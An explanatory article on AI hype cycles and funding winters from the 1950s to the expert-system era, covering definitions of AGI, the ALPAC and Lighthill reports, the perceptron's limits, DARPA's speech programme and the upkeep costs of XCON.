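# AI hype cycles since the 1950s and the claim that no one knows how to build artificial general intelligence

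## What "hype cycle", "AI winter", "AGI" and "knowing how to build it" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things for which people need intelligence, such as proving theorems, translating texts or holding a conversation. In several periods since the 1950s, researchers promised a great deal, sponsors lost patience and money became scarce. Many people infer from this history that current forecasts of machines with general, human-like intelligence are overconfident too. Some add that no one knows how to build such a machine. Both arguments use terms with more than one meaning, and people who seem to disagree about the facts are sometimes using the same term differently.

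### Winters and cycles

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI research and interest in it fall sharply after high expectations go unmet. The phrase echoes "nuclear winter" and came into common use after a panel discussion among researchers in 1984.

"Hype cycle" loosely means the pattern of rising expectations, disappointment and partial recovery that many people see in the history of AI, though others dispute that the pattern is real. It is also the name of a chart that the consultancy Gartner has published since 1995 for companies deciding when to invest in a new technology. Gartner divides the life of a technology into five phases. In the "innovation trigger", a possible breakthrough attracts publicity, often before any usable product exists. In the "peak of inflated expectations", success stories multiply, along with a larger number of failures. In the "trough of disillusionment",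 trials disappoint, some suppliers go under, and investment continues only if the survivors improve their products. Companies gradually learn what the technology is good for in the "slope of enlightenment", and mainstream adoption follows in the "plateau of productivity".

The chart also draws on a separate idea about performance. According to CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*, a technology's maturity supposedly follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly while people understand the fundamentals poorly, then steeply, then levelling off at the technology's own limits. Opinion and performance can therefore move in opposite directions, and a technology may be in Gartner's trough just as it starts to work. Gartner's sequence also ends in success, whereas people who call AI "just another hype cycle" usually mean that it will fail.

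Discussions of AI hype and winters tend to conflate inflated expectations, funding cuts and a lack of technical progress. These often occur together, but none implies the others. A forecast can be thirty years too early about a method that eventually works. A government can cut a research budget because its priorities have changed. Research can also progress with little funding. Theoretical work on neural networks continued in the 1970s, when money for it was hard to find, and new results revived the approach in the mid-1980s.

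The distinction matters when predicting from precedent, because that requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to the present one to predict it. Past failed promises are a reason to distrust the dates researchers announce, while past budget cuts are some evidence about budgets. Showing that today's methods will stop improving would require examples of earlier methods that stopped improving and a reason to think today's methods resemble them.

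### Symbolic AI and neural networks

Until about 1990 the dominant approach was symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by rules that people write. A programmer might store the rule "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis". The program checks its rules against the facts it holds, adds any conclusions to those facts and repeats until it reaches an answer or nothing new follows. Other symbolic programs search by trying sequences of permitted steps until they reach a goal. With *b* options at each step, there are *bⁿ* possible sequences of *n* steps, so ten options and ten steps give ten billion. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion, and it is one reason programs that did well on small puzzles failed on larger problems. An expert system, the main commercial product of the approach, is a symbolic program that applies rules collected from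 human specialists to a narrow task. People can read and check such rules, but someone has to write every one, and the programs could make absurd mistakes on cases the writers had not foreseen.

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns the strengths of the connections, called weights, from data. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a simple function: *y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)*. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program compares the network's output with the right answer, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times. Deep learning uses networks with many layers of units. A large language model, the kind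 of system behind ChatGPT, is a deep network that developers first train to predict the next word of a text. Scaling means improving such networks by using more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers, mostly weights) while keeping the basic method. Developers know the training procedure exactly, but they generally can't tell from billions of weights why a network gives a particular answer.

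### Where the term "AGI" came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the laboratory Google DeepMind, traces the term's first known use to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Gubrud used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can take over almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

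The people who made the term common did not know of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin about machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought its working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel credits Legg with coining the term and himself with spreading it. Legg later co-founded DeepMind and brought the term to DeepMind, one of the laboratories that made AGI their goal. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date his suggestion to 2001 and the book to 2007, the year usually given for it, but Goertzel remembers the suggestion as "2002 or so" and the book as 2005.

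The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using in much the same sense. Goertzel disliked it because the opposite would be "weak AI", an odd label for a program that plays chess as well as Deep Blue did. The philosopher John Searle had also already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel had doubts about "AGI" too. He pointed out that no real system is completely general, and Legg had co-written a paper that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence.

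The term was partly a product of an AI winter. In the 1990s, researchers who talked of building thinking machines risked being taken for cranks, as Goertzel recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), and a small group who wanted to return to the field's original ambition adopted the term "AGI". The 2007 book described AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were created. Unlike Gubrud's definition, that description includes no human standard. It also does not mention economic value, which OpenAI later made central to its own definition.

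### What people mean by it now

The most influential company definition comes from the Charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It dates from 2018 (heise online, *OpenAI redefines its mission*, 2026). Under this definition, a system is judged by the work it can do largely on its own. The Charter does not specify which humans or jobs it means, or how large a share counts as "most".

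*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a psychological standard, defining AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, using tests adapted from those psychologists give people. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and only a system that scores 100 counts as AGI. The paper states that it measures human-level cognition and does not try to predict which jobs a system could take over.

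DeepMind's researchers treat AGI as a matter of degree. Their Levels of AGI scheme separates how broad a system's abilities are from how well it performs. According to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a general system counts as "Competent" if it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks; the systems of about 2024 reached only the level below, "Emerging". Burnell and colleagues have since proposed comparing systems with a representative sample of adults on ten mental faculties. They deliberately assess only what a system can do, not how it does it, so a machine could qualify without anyone understanding how it works. Legg now distinguishes "minimal AGI", an agent that handles the mental tasks most people can do, from "full AGI", which also covers exceptional feats such as new scientific theories. In an interview reported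 in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he placed full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so forecasts can differ by that much depending on which of the two they mean.

People can agree about what GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, did and still disagree about whether it was AGI, because they define the term differently. That year Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do many things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that he regards generality and level of intelligence as independent. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow, while an early language model was general but not very good. GPT-4 qualifies as AGI by that criterion. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, it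 scored 27 out of 100, with zero for reasoning about novel problems and zero for storing new long-term memories. Its successor GPT-5 scored 57 in 2025, still with zero for memory storage.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, found the same split in a broader comparison. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform an educated adult on many tasks, and checked it against several families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim could pass under definitions based on performance on selected tasks, but failed under those that required a full range of human abilities or efficient learning of unfamiliar skills. He chose and scored the definitions himself, and nobody has yet independently repeated the comparison, but the basic result follows from how the definitions are worded. Defenders of the claim can reply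 that the stricter definitions require the wrong things, since a machine might do most of an adult's job without an adult's memory. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument, but notes that it concerns which definition to adopt.

He also concludes that more evidence about capabilities will not by itself end the dispute, but this may be true only for machines that meet some of these definitions and not others. A machine that did everything any person can do would satisfy nearly all of them. One exception comes from Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, who told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet first. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted yet. Even GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model of September 2026 that prompted the Society's review, had not been directly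 evaluated on several of the proposed dimensions.

Instead of "AGI", many forecasts and surveys use "human-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that match humans at nearly all tasks. Some surveys say "high-level" instead of "human-level", and the version that Aguilera Briones cites requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is much harder to meet than OpenAI's "most economically valuable work".

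### Three senses of knowing how to build something

In the strongest sense, knowing how to build something means having a construction plan, which is a specified method known to be sufficient. In a weaker sense, it means having a promising method, which its users expect to be sufficient once they extend it, though they cannot prove this. An explanation differs from both because it is a theory of why the method works. Builders may lack an explanation even when their machines work well.

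The steam engine went through all of these at different times. Thomas Newcomen spent years on trials with a promising method, condensing steam under a piston so that air pressure would push the piston down. In 1712 one of his engines pumped water out of an English coal mine. From then on a construction plan existed, in the sense that a competent engineer who copied the engine could expect the copy to work. James Watt patented a far more efficient design in 1769. Sadi Carnot did not analyse how much work an engine can get from heat until 1824, and he still thought of heat as a kind of fluid. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson gave the theory a sound basis around 1850. Newcomen could draw on earlier experiments with vacuums and air pressure, but the science that explains his engine came more than a century after it.

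This should not be too reassuring, because inventors of perpetual-motion machines also had methods they found promising, and the same theory eventually showed that no such machine can work. An explanation can rule out an approach as well as justify one. It can also identify the limits of an approach. For example, an engine running between a hot source at absolute temperature *T₁* and a cold one at *T₂* can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T₂/T₁* of the heat into work, a limit that tinkering alone could not have established with certainty.

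In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company was confident that "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", a sentence quoted in TechRadar's *How Arthur C Clarke predicted the rise of AGI* (2026). The word "confident" suggests that OpenAI had a promising method, since a company with a construction plan could point to a finished machine or a proof. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, disputes the claim. In remarks reported in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), he objects that scaling laws, the measured patterns in how networks improve with more data and computation, are only empirical observations, like Moore's law about the growing number of transistors on a chip. He is right that a pattern is not a theory. But chip-makers used Moore's law as a guide for decades, so the lack of a theory does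 not show that a trend is about to end, though it does leave people unable to say when it will.

"No one knows how to build AGI" is therefore easy to defend if it means that no one has a construction plan and AGI means a demanding standard, such as a full score on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. Nobody has built such a system or shown that a particular method must produce one. (The claim is already false under Agüera y Arcas's definition of AGI, because the method that produced GPT-4 counts as a construction plan.) The claim is also easy to defend if it means that no one can explain how AGI would work, but that proves less than it seems to, because people built steam engines for a century without being able to explain them. It is contestable if it means that no one has even a promising method. Whether scaling and its extensions are such a method depends on evidence about what they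 have achieved and where they have stalled. Newcomen had no construction plan until his engine ran, so the lack of one for AGI doesn't settle whether anyone has a promising method.

### The periods in outline

Accounts of the field's history usually distinguish the following periods, with boundaries that vary by a few years from one writer to another:

- 1956 to the early 1970s: early optimism, followed by the first major cuts
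- The 1980s: renewed expectations and investment
- From 1987 through the 1990s: decline
- Since 2012: the present rise

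## Archives, 1955 to 1980: early promises and the first funding cuts

Official reviews, laws and letters from the period only partly support the usual account of the first AI winter, in which researchers promised thinking machines, failed to build them and lost their funding in the early 1970s. After separate critical reviews, American agencies gave up on machine translation and the British research council lost confidence in much of AI. But Congress also restricted military spending on research for reasons unrelated to AI, and one large American programme ended just after meeting its targets.

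### Who paid for early AI

In 1955 four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop on "artificial intelligence". The foundation gave them 7,500 dollars, about half of what they wanted, and they held the workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. A permanent research programme needed far more, and in the United States that usually meant military money. The historian Thomas Haigh notes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that the armed services supplied about 80 per cent of federal research and development funding in the 1950s. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote their first theorem-proving program while working for the RAND Corporation, which existed to support the Air Force. The Navy paid for Frank Rosenblatt's neural networks, and the Navy and Air Force both funded Marvin Minsky's early work at MIT.

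The main sponsor of AI research in the 1960s was the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). It reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world, mostly at MIT and Stanford. ARPA chose well-connected groups without formal competitive review and did not require them to deliver anything specific. J. C. R. Licklider, the first director of its computing office, had taught at MIT. He funded MIT lavishly, went back there to run Project MAC, the ARPA-funded laboratory that housed Minsky's group, and then returned to ARPA to direct the office again.

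ARPA funded AI in the same way as computer graphics and the network that became the Internet, though the arrangement looks too cosy now. AI also cost little compared with military computing projects such as the SAGE air defence network. Haigh thinks the real weakness was that the field depended on a few laboratories with expensive computers and had no commercial products that might have attracted other sponsors. Researchers therefore had to convince a handful of officials that a spectacular success was close. Simon and Minsky confidently forecast human-level machines in these years, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus ridiculed them.

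ARPA asked for no specific results, so it is often hard to say whether a group that later lost funding had failed. Machine translation is easier to judge because its sponsors wanted a definite product and eventually checked whether they were getting it.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated Russian into English. The program used 250 words and six grammar rules to translate more than sixty sentences that the organisers had picked beforehand. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said that machines might be translating in important fields within five years, perhaps three. American agencies wanted to read Soviet science, and they spent about 20 million dollars on machine translation over the next decade.

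Longer dictionaries did not bring the programs much closer to usable translations. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave one reason in 1960, using the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child who has lost his toy box. Readers know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. A program with only a dictionary and a grammar can't tell which pen is meant. It would also need facts about the usual sizes of things, along with countless others, and Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to supply them all.

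In April 1964 the government set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), seven scientists under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. They included linguists who worked with computers and one AI researcher, Alan Perlis. The committee found that there was no shortage of human translators, and that machine translation still needed a human editor, which made it slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as ordinary translation. In 1966 it concluded that there was no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation.

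American funding for machine translation then largely ended, which went further than the committee had recommended. It wanted the government to support basic research in computational linguistics, better methods of evaluating translations, and tools to speed up human translators. It had also considered a narrow question, mainly what American agencies should pay to have Russian documents translated into English. By 1970 the US Air Force was using a machine translation program called Systran, and from 1977 a Canadian program translated weather bulletins, which use a small vocabulary and repetitive grammar.

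This cut fits the usual story best of all the early ones. It followed a public promise with a date and a comparison with the existing alternative, and sponsors acted on the result. The committee was right about the methods and costs of 1966. It claimed only that no useful system was in sight, and its evidence could not show what different methods might do later.

### The perceptron and the 1969 book

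Rosenblatt's perceptron attracted even bolder claims. In July 1958 the Navy showed reporters a simulation of it on an IBM computer. In fifty trials, the simulation learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its own existence.

In Rosenblatt's perceptron, light sensors sent signals through fixed, largely random connections to a set of intermediate units, and adjustable weights linked those units to an output. Because only this last set of weights changed during training, people call it a single-layer network. With two inputs, the output is 1 if *w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b* is greater than 0, and otherwise it is 0. The training procedure changes the weights only when the output is wrong. If the output is 0 and should be 1, the procedure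 adds each input to its weight and raises *b* by 1; in the opposite case, it subtracts each input from its weight and lowers *b* by 1. Rosenblatt showed that this procedure finds correct weights after a finite number of corrections, if such weights exist.

For some simple tasks they don't. Exclusive-or (XOR) is the rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single-layer perceptron that takes the two inputs directly would have to satisfy four conditions:

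- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so *b* ≤ 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so *w₁ + b* > 0.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so *w₂ + b* > 0.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so *w₁ + w₂ + b* ≤ 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w₁ + w₂ + 2b* > 0, or *w₁ + w₂ + b* > −*b*. Since *b* is zero or negative, −*b* is zero or positive, so *w₁ + w₂ + b* must be greater than 0. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights satisfy all the conditions, and no amount of training can find them.

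Adding a second layer makes it possible to compute XOR. One unit outputs 1 when at least one input is 1 (*x₁ + x₂* − 0.5 > 0), and another outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 (*x₁ + x₂* − 1.5 > 0). An output unit subtracts the second result from the first and outputs 1 if the difference is greater than 0.5, which gives the correct answer in all four cases.

Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert proved much more general results in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). One concerns parity, which is whether the number of marked points in a picture is odd or even. XOR is parity for two points. Minsky and Papert showed that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one of its intermediate units is connected to every point in the picture, which defeats the purpose of combining many small, local observations. Their theorems do not apply to networks that can learn in several layers, but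 they judged, without proof, that this extension would probably prove "sterile". That was reasonable at the time because nobody had a good way to train the inner layers. A unit that jumps from 0 to 1 usually gives the same output after a small change in a weight, so the trainer cannot tell whether the change helped.

Many people nevertheless came to believe that the book had shown neural networks to be a dead end. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that this "official" interpretation owed much to the rise of symbolic AI, whose leaders had gained authority and control over resources. He points out that researchers could read the same results in several ways, and that they rewrote the official history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s. His earlier *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (1993) discusses separately how the dispute ended for Rosenblatt and for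 two other research groups. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had struggled to train networks with more than one layer and moved in the 1960s to adaptive filters, which became useful in telecommunications. The group at the Stanford Research Institute turned to symbolic methods for its robot, Shakey. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

The decline began before 1969, so the book cannot have been its only cause. Papert (1988) complained that the standard history had cast him in a "romantic story" about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial. There was also no equivalent of ALPAC, whose members advised sponsors by weighing results against costs. The most influential critics led a rival approach that competed for the same money. Their mathematics was correct, but their pessimism about deeper networks was mistaken, and readers who treated the two as a single finding dismissed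 a method that later worked.

### The Lighthill report

Britain's largest AI group was at the University of Edinburgh, where Donald Michie had directed the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception since 1966. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), which draws on the archives of the Royal Society, describes the department as an unhappy place by 1970. The psychologist Richard Gregory, who had done much of the administration, left that year for Bristol. His colleagues fell out over who should take on his duties and who should have access to the computers. The university considered giving Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had turned to studying the mind, a department of his own. Edinburgh was also pressing for a PDP-10, an expensive American computer that would run the software American laboratories shared.

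The Science Research Council, which funded university science, was worried about the cost and the lack of promised results. It asked Sir James Lighthill, a mathematician famous for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies from four other scientists.

Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed text or inferring chemical structures. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. He approved of both, though he thought they had achieved less than people had hoped. He put category B, "building robots", between them and also called it the bridge. It included chess programs, programs that reasoned about toy blocks, and actual robots, and he thought it had largely failed.

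James Lighthill had reason to be impatient. Respected scientists had written to him in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Yet after twenty-five years of work, the best chess programs played at the level of county club members. Conventional engineers had meanwhile built an automatic landing system for aircraft that outperformed human pilots. General-purpose AI programs had disappointed everywhere. The programs that succeeded, such as Dendral, which inferred molecular structures from laboratory measurements, relied on a great deal of detailed knowledge that people had put in.

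Lighthill blamed this above all on the combinatorial explosion. With 30 choices at each of 10 steps, there are 30¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 6 × 10¹⁴. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would need almost 19 years to try them all, and an eleventh step would raise that to about 560 years. Even a computer a thousand times as fast could search only about two steps further in the same time, because two more steps multiply the number of sequences by 900.

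Programs narrow the search with heuristics, rules of thumb for ignoring unpromising choices. If a heuristic keeps only 3 of the 30 choices at each step, 59,049 sequences remain, and the same computer can check them in a fraction of a second, though the right one may have been discarded. Lighthill replied that people had to supply these rules from their own experience of each problem, so the intelligence was still human. He doubted that the technique would work for large bodies of knowledge. Even Terry Winograd's much-admired program needed a large computer to hold a slow conversation in ordinary English about coloured blocks on a single table top.

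Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, thought that Lighthill had misdescribed category B. He proposed that the B should stand for basic research, which looked for principles of intelligent behaviour and had already given the other two categories many of their ideas. He wrote that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and that their work was precisely to find good heuristics. Because no one could yet tell how far such heuristics would go, he called Lighthill's pessimism "almost an act of faith". But he also judged much of British basic research in AI to be about seven years behind the American laboratories, and he advised against spending a large sum on it at once.

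The other replies did not split neatly for and against Lighthill either. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with him and thought "artificial intelligence" covered activities too varied for a single policy. He still defended machine translation, which he called a technological failure but not an intellectual one. Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill against the claims made for machine intelligence as a technology, but had some sympathy for Sutherland's version of category B. Michie objected that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans, whose country was making at least twenty times the British effort. He compared experimental robots to wind tunnels, since engineers build wind tunnels to test theories of flight and nobody judges aerodynamics by whether a wind tunnel is useful in itself.

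John McCarthy, the Stanford researcher who had co-organised the Dartmouth workshop, made a similar complaint in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* (1974). He held that AI studied the structure of problems and information, regardless of who or what solved them, and that Lighthill's scheme had no place for this. He also criticised his own field. Too many researchers got a computer to do something new and reported it without explaining how the program worked. Others had invented a general scheme, believed any kind of knowledge would fit into it, and published predictions based on that belief. McCarthy thought one such scheme would probably succeed eventually, but he wished the inventors would express their hopes more cautiously.

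In *What is science for?* (2020), the historian Jon Agar uses Lighthill's papers to show that the research council gave him a "preliminary steer" before he began. Agar also finds that Lighthill had a motive of his own, a career-long conviction that the best research stays close to practical problems. In 1982 Lighthill wrote to the head of the body that succeeded the council that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Michie had drawn the field for the same council in the 1960s as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge between them. Agar believes that Lighthill took his three categories from Michie's drawing, directly or at second hand.

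Haigh goes further, stating that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. The steer and the later letter are consistent with that, but they don't prove it, and Bushell describes the report's independence as a matter of debate. If Haigh is right, the report is weak evidence that an impartial judge found AI wanting. Whatever the council's motive, Lighthill was right that the general-purpose programs of 1972 did not scale up, and McCarthy, despite his irritation, rated the field's success as only moderate. Lighthill was less reliable about what would stay difficult. He thought machine recognition of handwriting appeared completely out of reach, but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques.

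Lighthill's report had made no costed recommendations, but money for basic AI research in Britain soon became scarce. Confidence did not recover for almost a decade, until a review in 1982 led to new funding under the government's Alvey Programme. It is much less clear whether the report also influenced sponsors abroad.

### DARPA's speech-understanding programme

Lighthill had dismissed the money already spent on machine recognition of ordinary speech as "wholly wasted", but ARPA was just beginning to spend more. In 1971 it started a five-year programme costing about 15 million dollars, this time with written targets. A group under Newell specified a system that would accept continuous speech from several speakers, know 1,000 words, and misunderstand fewer than 10 per cent of sentences within a limited subject.

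Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, met the targets in 1976. It knew 1,011 words and correctly understood about 95 per cent of the test sentences from five speakers. Its grammar allowed an average of about 33 words to come next at any point, so the possible word sequences multiplied about as fast as the possibilities in a program with 30 choices at every step. Its designers turned all the permitted sentences into one large network of sounds. As speech came in, Harpy compared it with many paths through the network at once and kept only the best few. Later speech recognisers kept this technique, which engineers call beam search.

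The percentage makes the achievement look broader than it was. Speakers had to use sentences that Harpy's grammar permitted, and on the computers of the day Harpy took far longer to process a sentence than a person took to say it. The speech scientist Dennis Klatt compared the competing systems in 1977 and found that only Harpy had reached the targets. A system from the company BBN understood 44 per cent of its sentences, but its task was much harder because its grammar allowed nearly 200 words to come next.

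DARPA did not fund the follow-on programme that the researchers wanted. The work was still being demonstrated in 1976, so the agency cannot have cancelled it in 1974, contrary to some popular histories, which say that DARPA felt cheated. The programme met its written goals, but officials may well have been disappointed because they had hoped for something that a pilot could talk to. DARPA may have lost interest because what the programme promised turned out to be less useful than it sounded.

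### The Mansfield Amendment

The politics of the Vietnam War also put pressure on American budgets. Many in Congress thought the military had too much influence over university research. Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969) therefore barred the Pentagon from paying for any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The clause is known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate.

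Historians disagree about the date of the legislation. Haigh places it in 1973 and connects it with ARPA's change of name to DARPA, which added "Defense" in 1972. The statute dates from 19 November 1969. In 1970 Mansfield asked the GAO, Congress's auditor, to check how the Pentagon was applying it. The GAO's review, *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, describes a restriction on research funds for fiscal year 1970. The act for the following fiscal year, which Congress passed in October 1970, used a looser test for the research costs that contractors passed on to the Pentagon. Their work needed only a "potential relationship" to a military function.

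The amendment's effect on AI probably outlasted its strict wording. In Haigh's account, DARPA attached more conditions to its money in the 1970s and required a more direct military justification, while the civilian National Science Foundation took on more responsibility for basic research. The laboratories that had relied on informal ARPA grants had the most to lose. Haigh denies that the 1970s were a winter for the field as a whole, and suggests that these laboratories' troubles receive so much attention because their members gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. He does not estimate how much money they lost because of the law.

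The amendment cannot have caused the cuts that followed the ALPAC report, which came out three years earlier, or the British cuts, because American law had no force over the British research council. The tightening at DARPA is different. The same rule applied to sciences that nobody accused of broken promises, so MIT and Stanford would have faced some of this pressure even if AI had met every forecast. In early 1970 *Physics Today*, the magazine of the American Institute of Physics, listed fundamental physics among the most vulnerable fields. University physicists worried that if they called their work militarily relevant to keep their grants, they would have to defend it to militant students.

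The two causes could also reinforce each other. A DARPA official who had to show a project's military use would have found that easier with a working product than with a program that stacked simulated blocks. The surviving evidence shows that American laboratories faced both pressures in the early 1970s, but not how much of the lost money was due to each.

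## Archives, 1980 to 2010: expert systems, their collapse and the long decline

The cuts of the early 1970s mainly hurt a few laboratories that depended on government grants. In the 1980s AI also had paying customers. Large companies set up AI groups, and Japan, Britain and the United States started expensive national programmes, but by the early 1990s much of the new industry had disappeared. Haigh, who denies that the 1970s were an AI winter, calls the two decades after this boom the real AI winter in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM). He has a good case, but some of the programs at the centre of the boom worked well and failed because they cost too much to maintain.

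### How people built an expert system

By the 1970s many researchers had concluded that their programs needed knowledge more than clever methods of reasoning. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford, which had helped create Dendral, then wrote Mycin, a program that diagnosed blood infections. The group later removed the medical rules from Mycin and kept the rest as Emycin, an empty "shell" for rules on other subjects.

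This was possible because an expert system stores its if-then rules separately from the inference engine, the general program that applies them to the facts of each case.

To build an expert system, specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed an expert, wrote down candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When an answer was wrong, they traced the rules that had led to it, asked the expert what should have happened and changed the rules. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a skilled professional.

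Suppose a manufacturer wants a program that completes customers' orders for computers. After the first interview, the knowledge engineer writes three rules:

- Rule 1: If the order includes a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller.
- Rule 2: If a controller has no slot and some cabinet has a free slot, put the controller there.
- Rule 3: If a controller has no slot and no cabinet has a free slot, add a cabinet with four free slots.

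A customer orders a disk drive and one cabinet, which is already full. Only Rule 1 applies, so the inference engine adds a controller. The controller needs a slot and none is free, so Rule 3 applies and the engine adds a second cabinet. Rule 2 then puts the controller in the new cabinet. No other rule applies, so the program stops. Nobody had to specify the order of the steps, because each change to the facts determined which rule came next.

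The expert looks at the result and objects that the drive's cable is too short to reach a second cabinet. The knowledge engineer adds Rule 4, which moves another part out of the main cabinet when a controller with a short cable needs the space. Rule 2 accepts any free slot and may still choose the wrong cabinet, so the engineer has to rewrite it too. A year later the company starts selling a drive with a built-in controller, which makes Rule 1 wrong as well.

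### XCON and the cost of upkeep

The best-known expert system configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which let customers choose the parts individually. A typical machine had about 90 components, and DEC's own attempts to automate configuration with ordinary programming had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the system, which he called R1 and DEC called XCON. *The Formative Years*, a history McDermott published in 1981, describes the project almost month by month.

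He spent several days with a DEC engineer, took home two manuals and wrote a prototype of about 250 rules in three months. It could handle simple orders, so he guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. DEC's experts then corrected its output for five months, by which time it had about 750 rules. Special cases had needed twice as many rules as the basic task. For two parts of the job, the experts swore that they had told him everything, and they turned out to be wrong. (The usual figure of 480 rules for the first release counts only the rules specific to configuration.)

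In late 1979 six experts checked the program's work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC put the program into regular use in January 1980, but from May to December staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five classes. Two of these, wrong rules and missing rules, concerned the program's configuration knowledge, so roughly one order in six exposed a fault in the rules. The 50 test orders had been too few to include most of the unusual combinations.

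McDermott also admitted to some luck. He and DEC nearly started with an older line of computers, the PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many components and less clear-cut constraints. He thought DEC would probably never have adopted the program if they had started there.

XCON saved DEC a great deal of money, though it's hard to say how much. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved more than 40 million dollars a year. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives 25 million a year and says XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy. Some popular accounts present the 40 million as a total for six years. The two annual figures are of the same order, but DEC had an obvious interest in reporting large savings.

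*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules after seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 60 changed rules a week. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was rewriting it in a new language designed to make maintenance easier.

The rules were hard to maintain because every new product could make old ones wrong and because rules affected one another. Among *n* rules there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or about 31,000 for 250 rules and about 19 million for 6,200. Most pairs never interact, and XCON's designers grouped the rules by subtask to limit the problem, but maintainers still had to know which pairs did. McDermott had noticed this by 1980, when his group rewrote the program and removed about 150 rules that were redundant or could be replaced by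 a more general rule. He concluded that adding knowledge bit by bit tends to produce a tangle that people find hard to read.

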